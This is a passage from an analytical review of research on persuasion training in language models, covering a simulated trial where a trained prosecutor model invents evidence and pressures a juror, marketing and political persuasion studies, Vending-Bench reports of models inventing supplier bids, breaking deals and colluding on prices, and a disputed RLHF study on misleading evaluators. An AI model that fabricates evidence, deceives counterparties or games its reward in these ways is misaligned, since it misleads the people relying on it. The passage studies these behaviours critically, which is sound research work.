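An increase in fabrication during training suggests that fabrication raised the reward, but it could also have been a side effect. Wei and colleagues looked for a connection between fabrication and reward by analysing 8,800 conversations with the stubborn juror, one for each combination of two prosecutor models, 100 test trials and 44 prompts. One prompt was the ordinary one, another defined all 42 strategies and forbade the misaligned ones, and the remaining 42 each told the model to use a single strategy.

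Some trials have stronger evidence and some prompts produce better arguments, so a simple comparison would be misleading. The analysis removes the average effect of each trial and of each combination of prompt and model. Suppose the juror's final belief averages 0.50 overall, but is 0.20 higher in one trial because the evidence is strong and 0.05 lower with one prompt. A conversation about that trial with that prompt should end at 0.65. If it ends at 0.75, the unexplained part is +0.10.

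Wei and colleagues make the same adjustment to the use of each strategy. If a strategy would normally appear in 40% of such conversations and does appear in this one, the unexplained part is 1 − 0.4 = +0.6. They then calculate the correlation between the two unexplained parts across all conversations. A positive correlation means the juror tended to end up more convinced than expected when the prosecutor used the strategy more than expected. To estimate uncertainty, they repeat the calculation 100 times, leaving out a different trial each time.

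Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information increased most in training and were among the strategies with the strongest positive correlations. Logical appeals and anchoring (using an initial piece of information as a reference point) also had positive correlations. The prosecutor could raise the juror's belief by legitimate means, but the reward did not favour those means over the others.

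The correlations can't show which strategies training will select, partly because prosecutors combine strategies within a speech. A fabricated confession usually comes with an argument about what it proves, and removing the averages for each trial and prompt doesn't separate their effects. The correlation between fabrication and belief will also understate fabrication's effect if the model invents evidence mainly when the juror resists, as it did in the case of the stolen clothes, because fabrication will then appear more often in difficult conversations.

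Correlations also depend on how common a strategy is. Suppose one strategy appears in half of all conversations and raises belief by 0.1, while another appears in 1% of them and raises it by 0.3. All else being equal, the common strategy's correlation is about 1.7 times as large, despite its smaller effect. But a model that happened to use the rarer strategy would receive a much larger advantage for it.

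Training can reinforce only strategies the model tries by itself, but in most of the 8,800 conversations the prompt specified which strategy to use. GRPO learns only from differences between conversations about the same trial. If every speech already contains a logical appeal, GRPO can't reinforce including one, however much it helps. This could explain why an effective legitimate strategy might not become more common while an effective illegitimate one did.

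Wei and colleagues propose that training favours whichever rewarding behaviours are easiest to discover. That fits their results, but they didn't measure ease of discovery. The paired comparison suggested earlier, in which the same juror judges a speech with and without its fabricated item, would be more decisive.

### Whether the model recognises its own fabrications

Wei and colleagues tested whether the models could recognise that their fabricated claims were unsupported. They collected these claims from three versions of each prosecutor, saved before training, after 50 steps and after 100, and asked each version about all three sets. This separates changes in the claims from changes in the model's ability to recognise them.

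They asked each question in the two ways mentioned earlier. In the direct version, the model saw the case background, the evidence list and the claim, and had to say whether the claim was true. In the other, the model was still in role. It saw the conversation up to just before the fabrication, and then the judge interrupted to ask the same question and required a truthful answer for the court record. Accepting the fabricated claim as true counted as an error.

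Each version of the model made fewer errors on claims from later in training, which suggests that the fabrications had become more blatant. A handwritten confession, for example, is easier to spot as an addition than a stray detail about someone's movements. But on the same set of claims, later versions made more errors than earlier ones. The model also made more errors in role than under direct questioning.

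Wei and colleagues found both deception and hallucination. The models accepted some of their own inventions as true even when they had the evidence, so lying can't explain the whole increase in fabrication, but they correctly rejected others, so confusion can't explain all of it either.

The decline in recognition is harder to interpret. Every claim in these tests was false, so a model that had become more inclined to answer "true" would make more errors without getting worse at telling true claims from false ones. A hundred steps of training to convince a listener might well have that effect. Including real items from the evidence list would have shown whether the model was also accepting more true claims.

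Wei and colleagues attribute the in-role errors to hallucination under pressure, but the errors could also be lies, since a prosecutor who intends to use a false claim has a reason to tell the judge it is true. A wrong answer in role therefore doesn't establish that the model failed to recognize the claim as false. The direct questions avoid most of this problem because the model isn't playing the prosecutor when it answers them.

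Some of the claims may also have been poor tests. Wei and colleagues illustrate the questions with an example from the 1804 trial of Francis Smith, who killed a man in Hammersmith during a ghost scare. The claim is that nobody reported seeing a phantom that night. Under their own auditing instructions, statements about missing evidence, such as "no witness saw", don't count as fabrications. A model that accepted this claim might have reasonably inferred it from a list with no such report.

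In a forgery case, the trained Qwen3-8B had raised the juror's probability of guilt to 0.92 before the final round. It then wrote in its reasoning that it needed irrefutable evidence to remove the remaining doubt, and listed a handwriting expert's testimony, a bank record and a witness who had overheard the defendant. It gave these items the next three numbers in the evidence list and presented versions of them in court. All three were invented, and together they could have added at most 0.08 to the reward.

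The reasoning in that passage starts with the intended effect and works back to evidence that would produce it, so the fabrication doesn't look like a slip of memory. The reasoning also contains no acknowledgment that the evidence is missing, which a lie would require. This is close to Frankfurt's idea of indifference to truth. In another trial, where the prompt prohibited fabrication, Qwen3-4B wrote in its reasoning that it would make no false claims, then gave a letter a date and a history of authentication that appeared nowhere in the evidence.

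### How far the results extend

The main experiments used models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues report that the reward for belief also increased Qwen3-14B's use of the 11 misaligned strategies, even though its training prompt defined and prohibited them. This makes the result less likely to be specific to one very small model, but 14 billion parameters is still small, and Wei and colleagues say the effect of scale needs more systematic study. A stronger model might confuse its evidence less often and also be better at inventing evidence that nobody would question.

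Nearly all of the strategy measurements depend on an automatic auditor, which is the same model that plays the juror. Unlike the juror, the auditor has the evidence list, so the model can identify a note as fabricated after accepting it in court. The training described here did not reward the prosecutor for deceiving the auditor, but the two roles may share weaknesses. A forceful tone that impresses the model as a juror could also affect how it classifies the argument as an auditor, which would create a correlation between measured strategy and belief.

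Wei and colleagues had doctoral students review the auditor's verdicts on 30 conversations, each judged for 11 misaligned strategies. The students agreed with 95% of the verdicts. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.81. For the six most common strategies, agreement was 91% and kappa was 0.78. The students disagreed with about 17 of the 330 verdicts, and nearly all of those concerned these six strategies.

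This is a good result, but the check was limited. The students reviewed the model's answers instead of judging the conversations independently, which tends to increase agreement. Two of the four models that supplied the conversations were untrained, and the other two had been trained with a penalty for misaligned strategies. None had been trained on belief change alone, so the check didn't cover the models that produced the main results. It also tested whether a strategy was present, not how many claims were fabricated.

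On the other hand, the auditor's instructions for identifying fabrication are cautious. It must find a specific invention, such as a named person, an object or a date, and leave out exaggerations, unjustified conclusions and anything doubtful. The examples from trained models include clear fabrications, such as tape-recorder-style confessions and forensic experts in nineteenth-century trials. It seems unlikely that the auditor erred enough to make a flat trend look like a rise from one claim to six.

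The larger uncertainty is whether training only exploits the peculiarities of one listener. When Wei and colleagues replaced the juror with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model from another company, the trained prosecutors showed a similar trade-off between persuasion and misaligned strategies. Liu and colleagues also found that their persuader worked on unfamiliar models, although full agreement ranged from 45% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 75% with GPT-5.6 Luna. These results are evidence against that explanation, but the listeners could still have peculiarities in common.

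*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared how language models and people respond to the same arguments. The arguments came from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge any reply that changes their mind. Eight models played the original poster and judged whether each reply would have persuaded them. Their agreement with the real posters was slight, with kappa between 0.079 and 0.178, and they were wrong in 41–46% of cases. The models agreed with one another considerably more than with people, so success in persuading a second model is limited evidence of success in persuading a person.

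How the juror answers may also matter. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade. The juror in the Old Bailey experiment was told not to reason aloud and to give its probability before its explanation. A juror that first worked through the evidence might have noticed the surveillance camera. Asking for a single number could also have made belief coercion more effective, because a prosecutor who announces that guilt is now 98% likely is suggesting an answer in the required form.

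Chen and colleagues found that models gave more weight than people did to signals of credibility, such as expertise and authoritative sources, and less to emotional appeals. Invented handwriting experts and bank records are signals of credibility, so a model listener may have encouraged them more than a person would have. Rewards from human jurors might instead favour invented emotional appeals, such as a story about a grieving widow.

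## Sales, elections and political conversation: whether the pattern holds elsewhere

The juror in the Old Bailey experiment trusted the prosecutor and kept explaining what evidence it still needed. Writers of advertisements, campaign speeches and social media posts don't get that help, because their audience usually reads one message and makes a choice. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to write all three.

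### Winning over a simulated audience

Each task began with a real document: an Amazon listing for an electronic product, the biography of a candidate for the US Congress, or a news article. The model wrote out its thoughts and then a short pitch, speech or post. It was told to attract buyers, votes or likes while staying faithful to the document. GPT-4o-mini then played twenty readers, each with a short character sketch (one was Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*). Each reader compared two versions and chose one without seeing the document.

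El and Zou tried two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the version that most readers chose, along with the thoughts that led to it. Text feedback does the same and also trains the model to predict the readers' comments on both versions. Unlike GRPO, neither method pushes the model away from the version that lost.

El and Zou trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on one set of documents and tested them on 1,024 others for each task. The simulated readers chose between text from the trained and untrained versions of each model. They preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches about 56% of the time with either method, and the trained Qwen's barely more than half the time. They preferred the trained models' text in 52–55% of the election comparisons and 52–58% of the social media comparisons.

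GPT-4o checked the test messages for five kinds of harm. The table gives the percentage it flagged, averaged over three rounds of checking.

| Harm | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Invented figures in elections | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
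| Populism in elections | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Invented figures on social media | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Two of these measures have little to do with misleading anyone. The populism measure flags phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken", and the measure of unsafe encouragement flags posts that glamorise danger or lawbreaking. El and Zou call invented figures "disinformation", and they count any number that doesn't appear in the source document as invented. This definition would include a true statistic from the model's training data and miss a false statement without a number.

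The relative increases sound much larger than the absolute ones. Qwen's rate of misrepresentation rose by 57% with rejection fine-tuning, from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15. If the true rate hadn't changed, two sets of 1,024 pitches would still differ by that much roughly one time in four. El and Zou's three rounds of checking don't resolve this, because they repeated the grading and not the training. The extra misrepresentation also came with almost no gain in Qwen's sales.

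The rise in Qwen's invented figures on social media is more convincing evidence. With text feedback, the number of posts containing them rose from about 17 to 49, which is too large a change to put down to chance. But Llama's fell from about 80 to 57 with the same method, and no other increase in the table is as large as that fall, relative to what chance would produce. Most of the rates rose, which is some evidence of a real effect, but a smaller and less reliable one than the percentages imply.

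El and Zou's abstract also combines results from different training runs. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from two different ways of training Llama. Rejection fine-tuning produced a sales gain of 6.3 points and a 5.7% rise in deceptive marketing, while text feedback produced a gain of 5.9 points and a 14.0% rise. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain of 4.9 points from text feedback with Qwen's increases in disinformation (22.3%) and populism (12.5%) from rejection fine-tuning. Llama's own increases with text feedback were 26.2% for disinformation and 8.5% for populism. Only the social media figures all come from one model and one method.

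Correcting the pairs doesn't overturn the result, and for election disinformation it makes the increase larger. However, the "increase in sales" is the 6.3 points by which the trained model's 56.3% win rate against the untrained model exceeds 50%, not a 6.3% rise in purchases.

### How much of the gain falsehood could explain

These rates limit how much misrepresentation could have contributed to the higher win rates. With text feedback, the share of Llama's pitches that misrepresented the product rose by 0.32 percentage points, while its win rate rose by 5.93. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a loss into a win, this would explain only 0.32 points of the gain. For Qwen on social media, the same calculation explains at most 3.1 of the 7.5 points gained. Unless GPT-4o missed most of the misleading messages, the gains came mainly from something other than misrepresentation.

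El and Zou labelled 20 messages by hand for each measure and agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of them, or 16 for unsafe encouragement. This suggests GPT-4o is reliable on obvious cases, but each set had only ten clean messages, too few to show whether it wrongly flags one clean message in a hundred. That error rate could account for everything it flagged in Qwen's sales pitches before training.

The readers' choices can't fully explain the rise in Qwen's invented figures either. If 1.66% of posts contain an invented figure, then at most about 3.3% of pairs include such a post, and so at most 3.3% of winners can contain one, even if readers always choose it. A model that copied the winners exactly would stay below that limit on similar articles, but Qwen reached 4.0% with rejection fine-tuning and 4.8% with text feedback. It may have learned a broader habit, such as including more specific details,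 and got some of them wrong.

One of El and Zou's examples fits this explanation. Before training, a model summarised a report of a bombing in the Pakistani city of Quetta without giving any numbers, so it couldn't get the death toll wrong. After rejection fine-tuning, it correctly reported at least 78 deaths and 180 injuries. After text feedback, it gave 80 deaths. Counting how many of the figures in each post were wrong, instead of how many posts contained a wrong figure, would help distinguish carelessness from a growing tendency to invent.

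Without a comparison model trained to imitate randomly chosen messages, it's hard to tell how much of the change came from the audience's choices and how much from further training on the model's own writing.

El and Zou checked whether real people also preferred the trained model's pitches. They showed 38 people pairs of sales pitches for 49 products, with one pitch in each pair from Llama before training and the other from Llama after training with text feedback. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the 55.9% it won with simulated customers. Their significance test treats all 925 choices as independent, but each person made about 24 of them, so the result is less certain than the p-value implies.

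This is good evidence that simulated customers can predict what people find appealing. It doesn't show much about whether people reward misrepresentation, because at Llama's rate of 2.6%, only about one of the 49 trained pitches would have misrepresented its product.

The harms also depended on who was reading. When El and Zou replaced the character sketches with demographic profiles, training still made the models more persuasive, by 2.4 to 8.8 points. Misrepresentation in sales rose by an average of 18% and populism by 19%. But invented election figures did not change on average, and invented figures on social media fell in three of the four comparisons. Unsafe encouragement fell slightly on average. El and Zou suggest that populism and exaggerated marketing appeal to many kinds of people, while other harmful tactics work only on readers with particular views or experiences.

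### Political conversations with people

People can draw on knowledge that a simulated audience lacks. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, talked to a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers contacted some participants a month later and found that 36–42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

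Hackenburg and colleagues tried to make the models more persuasive in two ways. They fine-tuned some of them to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations from an earlier stage of the study. They also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply will change a participant's opinion. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. Like the sampling test on sycophancy described earlier, this second method selects among replies without changing the model that writes them.

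| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model chooses Llama's replies | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Llama imitates persuasive conversations | +0.26, not clearly above zero | +4.89 |
| Llama is told to fabricate | −0.73, not clearly below zero | −2.51 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

The reward model raised the effect of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their drafts resembled one another, so choosing among them made less difference.

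Imitation made the Llama models more accurate but not clearly more persuasive. Their accuracy may have improved because some of the conversations they copied came from GPT-4o, a stronger model. Imitation had worked for El and Zou, whose readers compared two messages about the same document. Choosing successful conversations from a large pool is a cruder way to find good arguments, since some of those conversations will have succeeded because the participant was easy to persuade.

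Accuracy fell most between the two versions of GPT-4o, but this comparison is less informative about persuasion training because OpenAI hasn't fully described how it changed the model's training, and nothing indicates that it was rewarding persuasion.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether falsehood caused the reward model's gain or merely accompanied it. They told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, which raised its share of inaccurate claims by about as much as the reward model had. The model became slightly less persuasive, and the reported p-value implies that any true gain was probably below 0.3 points. If inaccuracy had caused the reward model's gain of 2.32 points, the instruction should have produced a similar gain. The main objection to this test is that lies a model tells on command may be clumsier than those a reward model selects from a dozen drafts.

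A second analysis supports the same conclusion. Across all the conditions in the study, models that made more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others that made the same total number of claims, but the total strongly predicted persuasiveness. Asking for facts and evidence raised the average effect to 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the prompt only asked the model to be persuasive. When asked for facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10 with other prompts, while the share that was accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The number of inaccurate claims per conversation therefore rose from about two to nine or more.

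The number of claims explains only part of the reward model's effect on persuasion. Each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point rise in persuasion, and the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation with the Llama models. At that rate, the extra claims account for about 0.35 points of the 2.32-point gain. The reward model must also have selected for something else, such as more relevant facts or clearer explanations.

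Training for persuasion can make falsehood more common even if falsehood is only a by-product. People in this study seem to have responded about as much to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones. In the earlier arithmetic, this makes *a* and *b* equal, so accuracy adds nothing to the reward. If making more claims raises the reward, the model can keep adding them after it has run out of true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training averaged 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across the whole study.

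This way of arguing can work very well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions, and found the AI more persuasive.

### Whether truth has an advantage

In politics, both sides can usually find true facts to support their case. Conspiracy theories have fewer true facts to support them, so *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) used them to test whether people are easier to persuade of the truth than of a falsehood. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued for or against it. An automated fact-checker rated 91% of the theories as false.

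| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

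GPT-4o changed people's belief in a theory, rated from 0 to 100, about as much when it argued for the theory as when it argued against it. The newer models were more persuasive overall, but some were better at arguing for the theories and others at arguing against them. A reward for changing beliefs would therefore often be about as high for promoting a false theory as for correcting it. The experiments don't show what training on such a reward would do, because none of these models had been trained to change beliefs.

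Arguments for the truth more often produced very large shifts, which the averages don't show. In the experiment without safeguards, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. A training method that gives extra weight to exceptional successes might therefore favour accurate arguments more than the averages suggest.

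Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its ability to promote the theories by nearly two-thirds but barely changed its ability to argue against them. Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to the 14.8% of cases in which the model failed to argue for the theory as instructed, often because the accurate information it presented led it to argue against the theory instead. In those cases, belief fell by an average of 14.4 points.

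Their figures suggest that weaker arguments mattered at least as much as changing sides. When the model did argue for the theory under the new instruction, it achieved 64% of the standard effect, or about 7.6 points. Restricting it to accurate arguments therefore accounts for the drop from 11.9 to 7.6, and changing sides accounts for the further drop to 4.6. This division is rough because the model may have changed sides on the theories with the least evidence, and because the comparison is between separately recruited groups.

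Costello and colleagues thus found some evidence that false claims help a persuader, which Hackenburg and colleagues didn't find. The topic may explain the difference, since inventing evidence should be more useful when there is little real evidence. But some of Costello's other results don't fit this explanation well. In the first two experiments, the most accurate quarter of the conversations in favour of a theory still raised belief by about 11 points. And Gemini made false claims more than twice as often as Claude but was less convincing. The instruction to be accurate may also have made GPT-4o more cautious, which would weaken its arguments even if people couldn't tell true claims from false ones.

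The accurate version of GPT-4o still persuaded people of theories that were mostly false. It could present suggestive facts without their context or combine true statements to imply a false conclusion. This is paltering, and penalizing only false sentences wouldn't stop it.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently from the other new models, although its prompt also allowed it to invent evidence. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote it, and refused outright in another 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average. A highly capable model can therefore still decline to mislead, at least when the request is this explicit.

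What a reward measures and when it is measured could matter as much as whether it concerns persuasion. After the conversations that promoted a theory, participants had a second conversation in which they learned that the AI had misled them and saw its false claims corrected. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. A reward based on the change in belief after this correction would have been negative for the misleading conversations. But few people outside an experiment get such a quick and thorough correction, and in most training the conversation ends before one could happen.

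Rewarding what people share might also favour the truth. In the last experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to publish it. The share who would publish a post supporting a theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after arguments against the theory. After arguments for it, the share rose by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and about 4 with Gemini, but none of these increases was clearly different from zero. People seem more careful about what they repeat in public than about what they believe. El and Zou's simulated readers had no reputation to protect, so their likes may have been a poor substitute for sharing by real people.

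### A simulated year in business

So far the goal has been to change somebody's mind. In many commercial jobs the goal is to make money, and persuasion is only one way to do it. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, measures how well they make money over a long period. Its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a single-player test in which a model starts with $500 and a vending machine and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. In a second version, several models run competing machines at the same location.

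In July 2026 the company reported on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In the competitive version, Opus 5 was told to make more money than the other models, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It invented bids from other suppliers, broke agreements with its rivals and ignored complaints from customers who were owed refunds. The models could write to management, but an automatic reply said only that their report "may or may not be acted upon".

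The rivals were GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), the three models began coordinating prices once they learned that their machines would compete on a busy street in San Francisco. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it. Both articles present $11,182 as Opus 5's average balance in this contest. However, Andon Labs lists that figure as the average of six single-player runs, so it isn't evidence that breaking agreements was profitable.

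Inventing a bid is a misleading strategy in the ordinary sense, since it works only if the supplier believes someone else has offered a lower price. If it gets the model cheaper stock, a reward based on profit would reinforce it, even if nobody meant to reward persuasion. But this reinforcement did not happen during the simulated year, because profit was a goal in the model's instructions and the model itself did not change.

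We can't tell from a finished model's behaviour what its training rewarded. Opus 5 might have learned to invent bids through reinforcement learning on tasks with similar incentives. It could also have picked up the tactic from human writing about haggling, or responded to a prompt that made winning the only aim. If it recognised that the suppliers were fictional, it might have treated the negotiation as a game.

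Andon Labs favours training as the explanation. Its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), about an earlier Anthropic model, argues that models misbehave when their training environment rewards it and then rationalise what they do. The hypothesis is reasonable, and the Old Bailey results show that a reward can have such an effect. Testing it on Opus 5 would require the same kind of before-and-after comparison.

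Comparing successive models gives only weak evidence on whether deception pays, because developers change many things at once. The results are also mixed. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model still joined price cartels but showed none of its predecessors' deception, and that it earned less than they did. However, GPT-5.5 had already earned more than Opus 4.7 in the competitive version without deceiving anyone, while Opus 4.7 invented quotes from other suppliers. In September 2026, Opus 5.5 gave suppliers fake price histories and misled them about agreed terms, yet it averaged $9,235, less than Opus 5.

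That month's most successful newcomer, GPT-6 Sol, averaged $14,428 and kept goods it hadn't paid for. The totals don't show how much of its profit came from those goods and how much from better choices about stock and prices. A more direct test would compare the prices the same supplier offers with and without an invented bid.

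## Rewarding human approval: a disputed finding and what stands without it

A supplier who believes an invented bid loses money, but someone who approves a chatbot's wrong answer may lose nothing and may never find out it was wrong. Approval is also a more familiar reward than profit or a change in belief, because RLHF is a standard way to train chat models. The most prominent experiment on whether RLHF teaches models to mislead people produced striking results in 2024, but a later re-examination found serious problems in the training code.

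### Higher approval, same accuracy

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three rewards. The true reward measures whether an answer is right. The human reward measures whether a person with limited time thinks it is right. The training reward is an automatic imitation of the human reward, used because asking a person about every output would cost too much. Training directly optimizes only the training reward. If the model raises it by exploiting a weakness that the imitation shares with people, human approval will rise too, while the true reward stays the same.

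Their reading task comes from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens. The model chooses between two answers and argues for its choice. In the programming task, from the APPS collection, the model writes a Python program, which counts as right if it passes all of the problem's tests (34 on average).

Wen and colleagues tried two training rewards for the reading task. One came from a task-specific reward model that imitated people's verdicts on answers and arguments like these. The other came from a general reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' responses. For programming, they first observed that people checking code ran only two or three simple tests per program, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. They used PPO to train models with about 7 billion parameters.

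Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
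|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. The bottom row shows the false positive rate, *b* in the earlier arithmetic. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in the mix of questions can't explain the increase. Most evaluators made more errors after the model was trained, so a few gullible people can't explain it either.

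In the first column, the evaluators did worse than chance at judging the trained model's answers. Their error rate rose by 15.6 points. If all the extra errors had come from accepting wrong answers, approval would have risen by about as much. It rose by only 6.0 points, so they must have rejected more right answers as well as accepting more wrong ones.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true reward, a comparison needed to blame the approval reward rather than training in general. Accuracy improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the approval reward. The reading model's explanations weren't very convincing, because it wasn't rewarded for improving them, and evaluators often marked its answers as "unsure".

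The reading models fabricated evidence both before and after training on approval. Before training, the invented passages were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, a model defending a wrong answer about open-access journals invented quotations with precise estimates of the economic benefits, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. Wen and colleagues didn't count fabrications, so their results show that misleading arguments became more effective, but not that they became more common.

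### The missing stories

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) began as a plan to extend this work to feedback from AI judges. Chandna and colleagues ran the original code for the reading task with the general reward model and again saw the training reward rise while accuracy fell slightly. But about 98% of the trained model's answers were the same letter, A in some runs and B in others. The model that Wen and colleagues supplied already chose B 88.5% of the time before reinforcement learning.

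A model that always chooses A is right about half the time, whatever the story. Chandna and colleagues looked for an explanation and found that the code cut each story off after 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. Llama 2, the model being trained, can take in 4,096 tokens, so its limit explains only part of the cut.

To find out how much this mattered, Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions of each story and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that it didn't for 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples. It was probably a competent judge, since it answered at least 92% of the questions correctly when it had the full story.

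The reward model had even less information. It received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether a quotation was real. The human evaluators it was supposed to imitate did have the passage in the final study.

Wen and colleagues' appendix lists the reward model's inputs, and the story isn't among them. But the list also omits the story from the policy's inputs, although the policy received the story's beginning, so few readers would have spotted the problem there. The main text describes the training as a standard RLHF pipeline.

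Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer inputs, and rewrote the prompts so that the policy reasoned before answering instead of afterwards. To see what the full stories contributed, they also ran an ablation that kept the new model and prompts but took the full stories away again.

| Run | Model and prompts | Story given to the policy | Story given to the reward model | Accuracy |
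|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Old | First 482 tokens | None | About 52% → about 50% |
| Ablation | New | Shortened | None | Stayed close to chance |
| Corrected | New | Full | Full | 49% → 72% |

With full stories, reward and accuracy rose together. Most of the gain in accuracy came from access to the story, since nothing else differed between this run and the ablation. Some of the gain may have come from learning to finish answers in the required format. A training curve in the appendix starts at 36%, which is worse than guessing, and ends at 70%.

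The ablation is harder to interpret. Chandna and colleagues report that reward hacking had already disappeared in this run, and conclude that the original result is fragile because it depends on an old model or an unrealistic prompt. However, they count a run as reward hacking only if accuracy falls as the reward rises. Accuracy fell by only about two points in the original run, so the reported disappearance means only that this small decline did not recur. Their definition also excludes a policy that learns to please the judge while its accuracy stays at chance, although that is still reward hacking in the ordinary sense.

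The new prompts also describe an added safeguard, an external checker that compares each quotation with the story and marks it for the judge as verified or unverified. A judge that sees these marks has a reason to penalise invented quotations even if it can't read the story. This could help explain the results of both new runs.

Chandna and colleagues also didn't measure how convincing the remaining wrong answers were. A model can become more accurate and also better at defending its mistakes, because both raise the reward. The corrected model still got 28% of the questions wrong, and only a new study with human evaluators could show whether people had become more likely to accept those wrong answers.

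They didn't repeat the human study, and they reran only one of the three training set-ups. Each corrected run needed eight high-end processors for about three days, which was hard to obtain on an academic budget. They expect the task-specific reward to have the same problem, since its reward model was also trained without the stories.

The programming result is more reliable. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense programs that people find hard to read. Chandna and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't test it, and they write that they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect.

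Programming is also the case that has least to do with persuasion, because a program can mislead an evaluator without containing any argument. The training reward came from two easy tests, so an incorrect program that passed them received the same reward as a correct one. The evaluators also wrote easy tests, and the trained model's programs passed those too. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator had written but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

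### The reply and what survives

Chandna and colleagues also published their article on the online forum LessWrong, with a reply from the original researchers, who say the reward models' flaws were a deliberate part of the design. A judge without the document imitates people who don't have time to check every answer against a long text. Earlier studies of how to supervise AI withheld the story from judges for similar reasons. The original researchers add that many companies shorten inputs to save computing power, and that they never prompted, fine-tuned or explicitly rewarded a model to deceive people. They accept that where to draw the line between intended and unintended deception is debatable, but they stand by their claim.

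This is a reasonable defence of using an imperfect judge, but not of using a judge with no access to the story. In one of the earlier studies that the reply cites, judges without the story had other help, such as a tool for verifying quotations. The defence also doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the policy, since a rater's lack of time is no reason for the policy to answer questions about a text it hasn't read.

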